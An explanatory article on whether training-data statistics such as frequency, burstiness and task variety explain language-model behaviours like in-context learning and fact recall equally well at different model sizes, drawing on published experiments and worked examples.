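# Do explanations based on training-data statistics hold at every model size?

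## What are training-data statistics, and what can they explain?

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Developers train it on a very large collection of text. Training-data statistics are measurable properties of that collection, such as how often a name occurs, whether its occurrences cluster, which other names appear alongside it, and in which order. Researchers have used these statistics to explain several things that language models do or fail to do. A data-based explanation names one of these statistics as the cause of a behaviour. Such an explanation might also hold for a larger model trained on the same text, since the statistics are the same, but this has to be tested.

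### How a model learns from text

Language models process text as tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words and punctuation marks. A document is then a sequence of tokens, and the probability of the sequence is a product with one factor per token, in the form that Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, give for standard training:

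P(x_1, …, x_n) = P(x_1) × P(x_2 | x_1) × … × P(x_n | x_1, …, x_(n−1))

Each factor is one next-token prediction. Suppose a model, given "The capital of Poland is", assigns a probability of 0.25 to "Warsaw", which is the next token in the training text. The penalty for this prediction, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, about 1.39. If the probability were 0.9, the loss would be about 0.11. An algorithm called the optimiser then changes the model's parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection.

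A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most parameters are weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as the strengths of the connections between the units of a neural network. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented the GPT-3 family, which ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters.

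Brown and colleagues list as a limitation of this training objective that it weights every token equally. The total loss therefore counts a name once for each time it occurs, whether that is twice or a million times. This is the simplest way the statistics of a text can shape the model.

A model is first pretrained on a very large and varied body of text, which produces a base model with broad abilities. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller dataset chosen for some purpose. Brown and colleagues estimate that this dataset typically has thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Both stages change the model's parameters, and each uses data with its own statistics, so a fact that is very rare in the pretraining text may be common in a fine-tuning set.

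An exposure is one occasion in training when the model processes a given fact or item. If six documents contain a fact and training passes over them twice, the model has had twelve exposures to it. Adding a billion documents on other subjects would not change that number, but the fact would make up a much smaller share of the data.

### Answers from the prompt and answers from the parameters

Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the definition of an invented word and asked for a sentence that used it. One of these prompts, which *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) reuses for other models, defines a "whatpu" as a small, furry animal from Tanzania. If the word is absent from the training text, a model can get its meaning only from the prompt, and can't use the word correctly once the definition is removed. Using examples or facts in the prompt to do a task, without any change to the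 model's parameters, is called in-context learning.

A model asked "What is the capital of Poland?" without documents or search has to answer from its parameters, because nothing in the question points to Warsaw. A factual question that a model must answer this way is called a closed-book question. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) uses the term in-weights learning for storing information in the parameters during training and later answering from it.

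The two kinds of learning often work together. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the largest GPT-3 model answered 64.3% correctly when the prompt contained only an instruction and 71.2% when it also contained solved examples. The examples showed what a question and an answer look like but did not supply the facts, so the test was closed-book in both cases. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the examples in its prompt or recognised tasks it had learned in pretraining. They thought it probably learned tasks with nonsense words from the examples, but they ruled this out for translation.

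To separate answers drawn from the prompt from answers stored in the parameters, researchers can make the two conflict. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) put a false statement into the prompt, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. "London" comes from the prompt and "Warsaw" from the parameters. But a model that answers "London" may never have stored "Warsaw". *Memory vs. Context* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated the test on 31 models and also asked its questions without any false statement. Several smaller models could not name the author of a single book in the test, so when they repeat a false author from the prompt, the prompt is not overriding a stored answer. Rewording the question also changed the share of answers from memory, in extreme cases by 80 percentage points or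 more.

### Frequency, clustering, company and order

The simplest statistic is frequency, the number of times an item occurs. In natural language, frequencies are very uneven. If one ranks the words of a large text from the most common (r = 1) downwards, the share of the text that the word of rank r takes up is roughly

p(r) ∝ 1/r^a

This is a Zipfian distribution, and the exponent a sets how steep it is. At a = 0, all items are equally common. Chan and colleagues give a value of approximately 1 for natural languages. At a = 1, the tenth most common item appears a tenth as often as the first, and the thousandth appears a thousandth as often. In a vocabulary of 50,000 items with that exponent, the ten most common items account for about 26% of the text, while the rarest 25,000 account for about 6%. Training on such a text exposes a model to a few items very often and to most items very rarely.

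Two collections of text can, however, share the same Zipfian curve and have little else in common. *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models* (2025) analyses text made by drawing letters and spaces at random. This text also follows an approximate power law, with an exponent in a realistic range, but it differs from real language in other ways. For example, all random words of a given length are equally likely, which is far from true of English.

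Burstiness is the tendency of an item to appear in clusters instead of evenly through the data. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a specialised medical term, which is frequent in medical articles and almost absent from general text. Suppose such a term occurs twenty times in a million articles. It could occur once in each of twenty articles, or twenty times in a single one. Its frequency is the same either way, but the difference matters a lot for next-token prediction. When all twenty occurrences are in one article, the model can draw on earlier ones to predict the last nineteen, which it can't do when each article contains the term only once. This requires that the article fit into the stretch of text the model processes at once.

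Researchers measure burstiness in several ways that are not interchangeable. Chan and colleagues varied the proportion of training sequences in which an item appeared three times before the model had to label it. Zhao and colleagues fitted the Zipf formula to the tokens within single training sequences. A lower exponent means more burstiness, because a rare term that keeps recurring lifts the tail of the sequence's curve and makes it flatter. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) uses two measures of token repetition, frequency and reliability. If a text contains "portal vein" and later "portal" again, frequency measures the return of "portal". Reliability is the proportion of such returns in which "vein" follows again, so a text could score high on one measure and low on the other.

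Yu and colleagues counted a country and a city as co-occurring when both appeared in the same document, and searched the 210 million documents of the Pile, the open text collection used to train the Pythia models. China and Beijing were in the top tenth of pairs by count, and Guinea-Bissau and Bissau were in the bottom tenth. The measure is convenient but rough, because a flight timetable that lists Poland and Warsaw counts as much as an encyclopedia entry that states how the two are related. It also requires access to the training data, so findings about frequency in models with undisclosed data rely on substitutes. For GPT-2, whose training text OpenAI has not released, Yu and colleagues used the counts from the Pile as an approximation. Fouilhé and colleagues used a general list of word frequencies for all their models.

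Co-occurrence ignores the order in which two names appear. "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" and "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" contain the same pair, but in the first sentence the model has to predict the city from the country, and in the second the country from the city. A count of documents that mention both names would not show whether a collection contained the first form ten thousand times and the second never.

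### From a statistic to an explanation

Three behaviours have become the standard cases for data-based explanations. Chan and colleagues argue that language models acquire in-context learning because their training text is bursty and contains many rare items. A model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fails to produce A when asked about B. The proposed cause of this failure, known as the reversal curse, is that A always came first in the training text. A model's success on a closed-book question depends on how many training documents contain both the subject of the question and the answer.

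Simple statistics can account for much of what models do. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) found that three quantities together explained up to 98% of the variance in the probabilities that models assign to words: the word's frequency, the probability of the short word sequence it completes, and its similarity in meaning to the context. For facts in particular, *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a close linear relation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the chance that a model recalls it correctly.

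These findings are correlations, but a data-based explanation also claims that the behaviour would change if the statistic changed. Frequency may not be the cause, because frequent facts also tend to concern larger countries and better-known people, and texts probably state them in more varied wording. The direct test is to alter one property of the training data, hold everything else fixed and train again. Chan and colleagues did this with small models and artificial sequences, but it is expensive with a large model.

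Other explanations attribute a model's behaviour to something other than the statistics of its training data. One possible cause is the architecture, the design of the network. Most current models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to select the relevant parts of the preceding text, and a different design might behave differently on the same data. The objective could also be the cause, because a model that learns only to predict the next token is trained on each sentence in one direction, whatever the sentence contains. A third possibility is the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters during training. Several settings of the parameters can fit the same text, and the optimiser may reach one of them sooner than the rest.

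These kinds of causes can combine. Chan and colleagues found that in-context learning did not appear in recurrent networks, an older design, when they were trained on the same data that had produced it in transformers. In their experiments, both the data and the architecture were necessary.

Developers usually join unrelated documents into sequences of fixed length, and the model predicts each token from everything before it in the sequence, including other documents. Zhao and colleagues pretrained models of 1.3 billion parameters both this way and with a restriction that let the model use only earlier tokens from the same document. Among the unrestricted models with sequences of 2,048 tokens, those trained on burstier data were better at in-context learning. Their average accuracy on text classification rose from 63.5% to 70.9% as the within-sequence exponent fell from 2.122 to 2.107. But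 the restricted model reached 70.5% with an exponent of 2.119, while an unrestricted model with the same exponent reached only 65.0%. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest that burstiness may have been associated with better results because burstier sequences contained less distracting material, in which case burstiness itself would not have caused the improvement.

A theoretical result shows in more detail how a property of the data can act through the optimiser. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, studied a transformer with two layers that can predict a token either from a memorised association or by copying from earlier in the prompt. In their experiments training found the memorised association first, because it was easier to reach. Wherever that association already predicts the next token correctly, almost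 no loss remains, and so the copying mechanism receives almost no push to develop. The push that is left, as a fraction of what it would have been, is approximately

f_r + (1 − f_r) × f_v

Here f_r is the share of tokens too rare to memorise, and f_v is the rate at which a common token is followed by something other than its usual partner, as when "Baker" rather than "Turing" follows "Alan". If both are 0.1, the fraction is 0.19, and the copying mechanism develops under about a fifth of the pressure it would otherwise have. Burstiness increases this pressure, which roughly doubles if the relevant pair appears twice in a long prompt instead of once.

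The derivation assumes, among other simplifications, that the memorised association is already strong and the vocabulary is large, and it applies to a far smaller network than any in commercial use. Still, it shows what a complete explanation based on training data might look like. The quantities in the formula are properties of the text, and the number of parameters is not among them, although these properties have their effect only through a particular architecture and training method.

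## Why would a data-based explanation be expected to hold at any model size?

The general case for expecting a data-based explanation to hold at any model size has three steps:

1. A statistic, such as the frequency of a name, belongs to the collection of text. It is the same for every model trained on that collection.
2. Training lowers the loss on next-token predictions at every size. If using the statistic lowers the loss of a small model, it should also lower the loss of a large one.
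3. An effect of the statistic in a small model should therefore recur in a large model.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) also uses the training objective to predict which tasks will be hard for language models. Much practical work depends on data-based explanations holding across model sizes, because few groups can afford to train a large model repeatedly on altered data. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry note in *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) that developers commonly train small "proxy" models instead, observe how a change in the data affects them, and extrapolate to larger models.

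### The claim that the dataset decides

The best-known statement of this view is a short blog post by James Betker (2023), *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, which drew on almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI. He wrote that on a given dataset nearly every model "with enough weights and training time converges to the same point". His examples were image generators, and he reported that sufficiently large networks with quite different designs produced the same images. He concluded that the dataset alone determines a model's behaviour, and that the architecture, the optimiser and the other settings only affect how efficiently computing power is used to approximate that dataset.

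The post reports no measurements, and Betker's claim is only about where models end up once they have "enough weights". That claim could be true even if small models behaved quite differently, so it does not support extrapolating from a small model to a large one.

Critics replied that a language model without attention would never catch up with a transformer, however much text it processed, because its tokens could not interact. Others pointed out that larger models can fit features of the data that smaller ones can't. Betker then narrowed the claim to the typical responses of networks with the same basic components, and described a comparison he would bet on. Suppose a transformer and a Mamba model, which replaces attention with a running internal state, both train on the Pile, while a second pair, both transformers, train on different data, one on the Pile and the other on Reddit comments.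 Suppose also that all four models reach the same score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Betker expected the average responses to be nearly identical within the first pair and quite different within the second.

One reader called this circular, since it compares only models that are already equally good. The objection is partly fair when the question is about size, because matching models by score removes much of the difference that size would make. But two models with the same score can still give different responses, so Betker's claim could have turned out to be false.

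Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, carried out a similar comparison with losses instead of responses. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved at different points in training, and plotted each checkpoint's loss on one set of text against its loss on another. The points followed a curve of the form

L_y ≈ K × (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

Here L_x and L_y are the two losses, E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that training on the given data could reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the pretraining data moved models to a different curve, but changing their depth or width did not, and replacing a Llama transformer with Mamba made little difference. After training on about 8 billion tokens from a version of the Pile, a Llama model with 417 million parameters had an average loss of 4.68 on the test tasks, and a Mamba model with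 421 million had 4.70. When the same designs were trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, the losses were 4.04 for Llama and 3.88 for Mamba.

This is strong evidence that the data matter more than the architecture for the relation between the two losses, but weaker evidence that small and large models behave alike. A larger model usually reaches a lower loss, so it is further along the shared curve, and the curve alone is not enough to predict how far. The test losses are also averages over broad tasks, so a large change in the recall of rare facts might barely affect them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether models on the same curve have similar representations or behaviour.

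*Let's Agree to Agree* (2019) provides earlier evidence from individual examples. It compared 27 image classifiers with the same design, each trained separately on the same images. At corresponding stages of training, they classified the same images correctly and made the same mistakes on the others. A group of 100 text classifiers also learned their examples in a shared order. The data seem to have made some examples easier to learn than others for every network in a group. However, all networks in a group had the same design, so the comparison did not test whether this holds across model sizes.

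But similarity between models does not always come from the data. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measured how similar the internal representations of 14 language models were, using a score called CKA that has a maximum of 1. The trained models averaged 0.612, while untrained models with random parameters averaged 0.864, so a large part of the similarity was due to architecture. Similar representations are therefore poor evidence of a dataset's influence unless they are compared with an untrained baseline. This does not refute Betker, whose claim was about outputs.

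### What changes along with size

The statistics of a collection are the same for every model only if every model trains on the same amount of it. Developers usually train larger models on more text. A common rule, known as Chinchilla-optimal training, keeps the number of tokens proportional to the number of parameters, at about 20 tokens per parameter in the experiments of Mayilvahanan and colleagues. Khaddaj and colleagues followed such a rule for models of 40 million to 760 million parameters, so the largest trained on about 19 times as much text as the smallest. A fact that occurred 10 times in the smallest model's training text would occur about 190 times in the largest model's, even if its share of the text and the Zipfian exponent stayed the same.

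To separate the effects of training data and model size, researchers use a size ladder, a series of models of increasing size trained on the same data in the same way. One example is the Pythia models, each trained on about 300 billion tokens. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) examined the four Pythia sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters, using nine versions of each that differed in their random starting values. He measured how strongly each model's attention heads attended to the immediately preceding token. Heads that do this are part of the mechanism for copying from earlier in a text.

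At all four sizes, such heads emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, and a single curve fitted to all the models accounted for 95% of the variance. But in larger models the heads appeared earlier, and their attention to the preceding token rose more steeply and peaked higher. All the models were trained on the same amount of data, so data quantity can't explain these differences. With only four sizes, all small by current standards, it is unclear whether the trend continues in larger models.

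Limited capacity is a more serious problem for the argument. The objective is the same at every size, but a small model may lower its loss most by ignoring something that a large model should learn. Betker made a similar point in a later post, *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?*, using the example of Mary Lee Pfeiffer, Tom Cruise's mother. Her name is so rare in training text that, he argues, storing facts about her wastes capacity "at least before a certain scale".

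Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, turned this intuition into a formula. Suppose a model can store a limited amount of information, M, and a fact accounts for a share f of its next-token predictions. Using one more bit of capacity for that fact lowers the average loss by about f. The model could instead use the bit to improve its predictions on the rest of the text. If the loss on that text falls with capacity as C + A × M^(−α), where C, A and α are constants, the bit would lower it by about α × A × M^(−α−1). The fact is worth storing only if f is the larger of the two, so the minimum frequency at which a model should learn it is

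f_min ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

As a model's capacity M grows, each additional bit used on ordinary text helps less, so rarer facts become worth storing. The derivation assumes that training uses the model's capacity optimally, which real training can only approximate.

Gu and colleagues trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. When they kept the mixture fixed and varied the model size from 14 million to 410 million parameters, accuracy on 320,000 biographies stayed near zero up to a certain size and then rose quickly to above 60%. In a separate experiment, they made some groups of biographies appear more often than others and recorded the lowest frequency at which a model still reached 80% accuracy. On logarithmic scales, this threshold fell along a straight line as model size increased. The slope was 1.152, fairly close to the 1.283 they had predicted from the loss on web text.

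The same general pattern appeared for real facts in the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, although the slope differed between families. Monthly Wikipedia page views served as a proxy for each fact's frequency, because the facts in the training data could not be counted. The comparison across sizes is also imperfect, because the models within each family were probably, but not certainly, trained on similar data mixtures.

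A large model may also compute the same answer in a different way than a small one. In theoretical work by Musat and colleagues, a transformer with two layers and one attention head in each can build only one version of the copying mechanism. With three layers, it can build three versions, each using a different pair of layers. When they trained these three-layer models on the same task, the starting values of the parameters, rather than the data, determined which version developed, and small changes in those values could switch the outcome.

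A training-data statistic can also stop predicting a model's answers when the model can get them another way. Betker reported that GPT-3.5 could easily name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son if the prompt first stated that she was Tom Cruise's mother. The answer then came from the prompt, so the rarity of her name in the training text mattered much less. Frequency in the training text can therefore correctly explain a model's answers from memory without predicting its answers when the prompt contains the fact.

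### Four meanings of "it holds at any size"

These results seem to conflict only if "it holds at any size" means a single thing. Trott found a similar ambiguity in claims that two models contain the same mechanism, which might mean that its parts have the same function, occupy the same position or develop at the same time, among other possibilities. For a data-based explanation, at least four claims need separating:

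- **Direction.** The statistic pushes behaviour the same way at every size. More frequent facts, for example, are always easier to recall.
- **Mathematical form.** The same kind of equation describes the effect at every size, such as a straight line against the logarithm of frequency.
- **Threshold or slope.** The numbers in the equation also stay the same, so a fact that needs 100 exposures in a small model needs 100 in a large one.
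- **Visible behaviour.** What the explanation was meant to account for, such as failure on rare facts, still occurs in large models.

The evidence mostly supports expecting the direction of an effect to hold across model sizes. Khaddaj and colleagues trained models of each size on ten datasets and measured their losses on six test sets. Datasets that gave a model of 57 million parameters a lower loss generally did the same for one of 760 million, although the small model used 175 times less computation. The agreement was weaker for the smallest models, with 40 million parameters, on two question-answering sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA. Because the ten datasets differed in many ways at once, the experiment shows that a dataset's overall effect tends to carry over, but not whether the effect of any single statistic does.

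On two other tests, HellaSwag and COPA, some of the small models did no better than random guessing, yet their losses still predicted how the large model would respond to a change of data. The data had affected these small models in a way that their accuracy alone did not reveal.

If a model is too small, even the direction of a data effect can be undetectable. When Gu and colleagues raised the proportion of biographies in the data of a 70-million-parameter model from 10% to 25%, accuracy stayed near zero. Someone with only these runs might conclude that frequency has no effect on recall, and would be wrong about the same model at higher proportions and about larger models. Gu and colleagues also saw the abrupt change in the loss, so measuring loss does not always solve the problem. Khaddaj and colleagues may have found smoother behaviour because they compared whole datasets on broad tests,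 where many separate thresholds would average out.

If the theory of Gu and colleagues is right, every model has a minimum frequency below which it does not learn a fact, and this minimum falls by a predictable amount as the model grows. The effect of frequency would then depend on model size, which in statistics is called an interaction. Saying simply that the explanation "generalises" or "breaks down" would be misleading, because the effect would keep the same form at every size while its threshold changed.

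### A worked example

Suppose a collection of text contains 100 million mentions of one million facts, and the frequencies follow a Zipfian distribution with an exponent of 1. The number of mentions of the fact at rank r is then

n(r) = 100,000,000 / (14.39 × r)

where 14.39 is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000. The most common fact gets about 6.9 million mentions, the fact at rank 10,000 gets about 695, and the last gets about 7. Assume that training passes over the text once, so that each mention is one exposure, and that a model learns a fact after a fixed number of exposures.

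If a small model needs 100 exposures to learn a fact, it learns roughly the 69,500 most common facts. A larger model that needs only 10 exposures learns roughly the 695,000 most common facts from the same text. Training the small model on ten times as much text of the same kind would have had the same result.

| Exposures needed | Mentions in the training text | Facts learned | Correct answers if every fact is equally likely to be asked | Correct answers if questions follow the frequency of mentions |
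|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 million | 69,500 | 7% | 81% |
| 10 | 100 million | 695,000 | 69% | 97% |
| 100 | 1 billion | 695,000 | 69% | 97% |
| 10 | 1 billion | 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% |

How much size appears to matter depends heavily on the choice of questions. When every fact is equally likely to be asked about, the score on the original text rises from 7% for the small model to 69% for the larger one. When facts are asked about in proportion to how often they are mentioned, it rises only from 81% to 97%, because the small model has already learned the facts that people mention most. A test restricted to the 10,000 most common facts would show no improvement.

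In the last row, where the larger model also trains on more text, even the rarest fact gets about 69 exposures, and 10 are enough to learn it. The model has learned every fact on the test, so its accuracy no longer varies with frequency, although the rule linking exposures to learning keeps the same form. In practice, a larger collection of text would also include new, rarer facts, and accuracy would probably vary with frequency among those.

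The equivalence between a larger model and more text assumes that learning a fact takes a fixed number of exposures, and this assumption can fail badly. Gu and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter model on a mixture with 20% biographies. After about 3,000 exposures to each biography, its accuracy was still near zero. Their theory sets the threshold as a share of the training data, which in the example is one in a million (100 exposures out of 100 million mentions). If the threshold were a fixed share, ten times as much text with the same proportions would leave the small model at 69,500 facts. Learning ten times as many would require a threshold ten times lower, and at the slope Gu and colleagues measured, this would take a model with about 7.4 times as many parameters.

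## Which properties of the training data produce in-context learning?

The claim that the statistics of language produce in-context learning began with an experiment on handwritten characters. Chan and colleagues noted that categories in standard image datasets are about equally common and recur at regular intervals. Words in text are bursty, meaning that their occurrences cluster together, and their frequencies are roughly Zipfian, with a few very common words and many rare ones. Many words also have more than one meaning. The researchers varied these properties one at a time to find out which ones matter for in-context learning.

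### The experiment with handwritten characters

The images came from Omniglot, a dataset of 1,623 characters from various alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. A training sequence consisted of eight images, each followed by a numeric label, and then a ninth image, the query, whose label the model had to predict. In a bursty sequence, the query's character appeared three times among the eight images. A second character also appeared three times, so the model could not succeed by repeating the most common label. In the remaining sequences, all the images were chosen at random.

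Each character kept the same label throughout training. In a bursty sequence, a model could therefore either remember the character's label from earlier sequences or copy the label next to a matching image. Both methods gave the same answer, so the training objective did not favour either. Earlier researchers had obtained in-context learning by changing the labels from one sequence to the next, which made memorising them useless. Chan and colleagues wanted to see whether in-context learning would develop when memorising also worked.

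They trained a transformer with 12 layers, a width of 64 and about 830,000 parameters, and gave it two tests:

- **In-context learning.** The prompt contained four drawings each of two characters that were absent from training, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. Only the prompt showed which label belonged to which character. The score compared the model's outputs for these two labels alone, so guessing would give 50%.
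- **In-weights learning.** The characters were familiar and had their usual labels, but the query's character did not appear among the eight images. The model had to answer from its parameters, and guessing would succeed about once in 1,600 attempts.

Raising the share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning, as did raising the number of characters. With the bursty share fixed at 90%, in-context learning improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600 and each one became rarer. Rotating and mirroring the images increased the number to 12,800 and improved in-context learning further. However, some characters look the same after rotation, so a single shape could have several labels.

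That may have contributed to the improvement, because giving each character several labels also promoted in-context learning in a separate experiment. A character's label varied between sequences but stayed the same within each one, much as an ambiguous word usually keeps one meaning within a text. Chan and colleagues also varied how much the images of a character differed, from one fixed image, to that image with random noise, to all 20 drawings. In-context learning tended to improve with the variation, even though varied images are harder to classify. The variation hindered memorising more than it hindered copying from the prompt.

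In-context learning required both burstiness and a large number of characters. In-weights learning developed much more slowly with 1,600 characters than with fewer, even at an equal number of exposures per character, so the slower memorising was not simply due to the model seeing each character less often.

In all these experiments the characters were equally common, and no model stayed good at both learning in context and memorising. Large language models can do both, so Chan and colleagues next gave the characters Zipfian frequencies, using 12,800 characters and 90% bursty sequences. At an exponent of 0, the model learned in context but memorised nothing. At high exponents, it memorised the common characters but lost in-context learning. At an exponent of 1, close to that of natural languages, it learned in context and memorised the ten most common characters. The model did not memorise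 the remaining characters at any exponent.

The match with natural language is suggestive, but Chan and colleagues call it a coincidence and caution that the best exponent may depend on the training regime. The result was also weaker on a stricter test, in which the model could choose from all the labels instead of just the two in the prompt. Its in-context accuracy at an exponent of 1 was then above chance but relatively low, because it often produced a label that was not in the prompt.

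Chan and colleagues tried 15 combinations of training settings for each of two kinds of recurrent network, which process a sequence one element at a time, at depths of 2 and 12 layers. No recurrent network exceeded chance on the in-context test, so a poor choice of settings does not explain the failure. However, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) point out in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* that recurrent and even simple feed-forward networks can learn in context under specific conditions, though transformers do so under a wider range of conditions.

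The experiments on data established that changing the data changes which kind of learning develops. But they used a single, very small model, so they could not show whether a model of another size would need the same amount of burstiness or number of rare items.

### How an induction head forms

In *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, Reddy (2024) looked for the mechanism behind these effects in a simpler system. He replaced the images with random vectors grouped into classes, and replaced the 12-layer transformer with two attention layers of one head each, followed by a small classifier. Each prompt contained eight labeled items and then a target item to classify. There were 32 possible labels.

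In this network too, more classes, more variation within classes and more copies of the target's class in the prompt all favoured in-context learning, and a Zipfian exponent of 1 allowed both abilities to develop. However, Reddy's network always ended up memorising if even some of the training sequences were not bursty, whereas the larger transformer had learned in context when 10% were not. Burstiness therefore favoured in-context learning in both systems, but the smaller network needed more of it.

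The network learned in context by means of an induction head. This mechanism finds an earlier occurrence of the current item and predicts whatever followed it. When "portal" returns after "portal vein", for example, it predicts "vein". In Reddy's network it works in four steps:

1. In the first layer, each label attends to the token immediately before it, which is its item.
2. The first layer copies the content of that item into an unused part of the label's representation, so the label now also carries a record of its item.
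3. In the second layer, the target compares its own content with these records and attends to the label whose record matches.
4. The second layer copies that label to the target's position, where the classifier reads it and gives it as the answer.

Nothing in these steps requires the network to have processed the item before, which is why the mechanism works for new items.

An induction head formed suddenly. To study its formation, Reddy added training sequences with entirely new items and random labels, which made in-context learning develop quickly. The network first learned only to choose one of the labels in the prompt, which raises the chance of a correct guess from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Accuracy then jumped to almost 100%. In all six training runs, the attention patterns of both layers appeared at the moment of the jump.

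Reddy then reduced the two attention layers to two adjustable numbers. One, here called a, sets how strongly each token attends to the token before it, and the other, b, sets how strongly the target attends to a matching record. With the classifier on top, this tiny model still reproduced the jump and all the effects of the data. To explain the jump, he simplified the classifier too, to a single number c, which sets how strongly the attended label influences the answer. With N items in the prompt, the target's attention to the correct label is then approximately

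attention = e^y / (e^y + 2N), where y = b × e^a / (e^a + N)

All three numbers start at zero. As long as c is zero, the answer does not depend on what the target attends to, so changing a or b has no effect on the loss. As long as b is zero, changing a has no effect either. Only c is under any pressure at the start. Increasing it lowers the loss at an initial rate of

(L − N) / (L × (2N + 1))

where L is the number of possible labels. For 32 labels and eight items this is about 0.044. The gain is small because it comes only from ruling out the labels that are missing from the prompt. But once c has grown, increasing b lowers the loss, and once b has grown, so does increasing a. Each change makes the next more effective, and the loss suddenly collapses.

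The formula also predicts failure when every possible label appears in every prompt, because L then equals N and the initial rate is zero. When Reddy trained the reduced model with eight labels, all present in each prompt, only two of six runs learned in context. The full network also became unreliable under this condition.

The induction head competes with in-weights learning (memorisation) because both lower the same loss. Reddy suggests that the two develop independently, at different speeds, until there is almost no loss left to reduce. More classes and more varied items slow memorisation, which gives the induction head time to form. More copies of the target's class in the prompt make the induction head form faster. With Zipfian frequencies, the network memorises the few common classes early, but the many rare ones keep the loss high enough for an induction head to form. If the Zipf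 exponent is much higher than 1, the rare classes make up too little of the data to have this effect.

This agrees with the formula of Musat and colleagues, in which memorised associations remove most of the pressure to develop a copying mechanism. It also gives a reason to expect the effect of the training data to depend on model size. If a larger network memorises faster, the same text could put less pressure on it to form an induction head. Reddy did not test this, and he notes that larger models may use other mechanisms. His network also kept its in-context learning to the end of training, whereas some larger networks have lost theirs.

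### The variety of training tasks

An induction head can only copy an answer that is already in the prompt. But some tasks require a model to work out a rule from the examples and apply it to a new case. The number of different rules in the training data is another statistic that matters for these tasks.

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model trained on a fixed number, M, of linear regression tasks could solve tasks that were not among them. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The model received a list of eight inputs, x, and had to predict y, which was calculated by multiplying each input by the corresponding number in w, summing the results and adding random noise. Each sequence gave up to 16 examples of the same task.

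Two ideal strategies served as standards of comparison. The memorising strategy stores all M training tasks, checks how well each one fits the examples in the prompt, and averages them according to fit. The weight of task i is

p_i ∝ exp(−E_i / (2σ²))

where E_i is the sum of its squared errors on the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise. This is the best possible strategy for the training tasks, but it does poorly on new ones. The generalising strategy, called ridge regression, ignores the stored tasks and estimates w from the examples alone:

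w = (XᵀX + σ²I)^(−1) Xᵀy

Here X contains the inputs of all the examples, y contains their values, and I is the identity matrix. The term σ²I pulls the estimate towards zero to allow for noise. Ridge regression is the best strategy when w could be any list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution.

With up to about 64 training tasks, a transformer with 8 layers and a width of 128 behaved like the memorising strategy. As the number of tasks rose, its predictions gradually moved towards those of ridge regression, and it became much better than the memorising strategy at new tasks.

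This change looked gradual, but Raventós and colleagues found a sharper threshold by adding training sequences without adding tasks. Below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra training encouraged memorising, as one would expect. Above it, the extra training brought the model closer to ridge regression, although memorising would have given a lower training loss. The threshold was the same whether they enlarged the batches or trained for more steps.

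In the standard run, the model processed 128 million sequences. With 32,768 tasks, that is about 3,900 sequences per task, so too few exposures to each task is not an obvious explanation. Raventós and colleagues also considered whether the model was storing blurred versions of the tasks. They compared the transformer with a memorising strategy that had the best possible amount of blurring, and the transformer still did better on new tasks.

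More complex tasks required more variety, but the threshold rose only roughly in proportion to the length of the list. It was about 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 tasks for lists of 8, 16 and 32 numbers. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, studied linear functions using a measure of variety other than the number of tasks. They also found that greater variety moved transformers from a specialised solution, which works only within the range of the training tasks, to a more general one.

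This is much harder to apply to language. A regression task is a list of numbers, but there is no agreed way to divide a collection of text into tasks, so no one can yet say whether a given collection is above or below a threshold.

### How capacity moves the threshold

Raventós and colleagues also trained a smaller transformer, with 4 layers and a width of 64. Its threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, about an eighth of the larger model's. Making the small transformer deeper or wider raised the threshold, but widening the larger one had no effect, so the effect of capacity may level off. A stronger penalty on large parameter values, which restricts what a model can easily represent, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse.

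Suppose a collection contains 8,192 tasks, which is above the small transformer's threshold but below the larger one's. Continued training on this collection should make the small model better at new tasks but push the larger model towards memorising. More variety favours generalising in both models, but the larger one needs more of it. Gu and colleagues found the reverse for facts, where a larger model needed a lower frequency to learn a fact. A greater capacity to memorise helps a model recall rare facts but can hinder its discovery of general rules.

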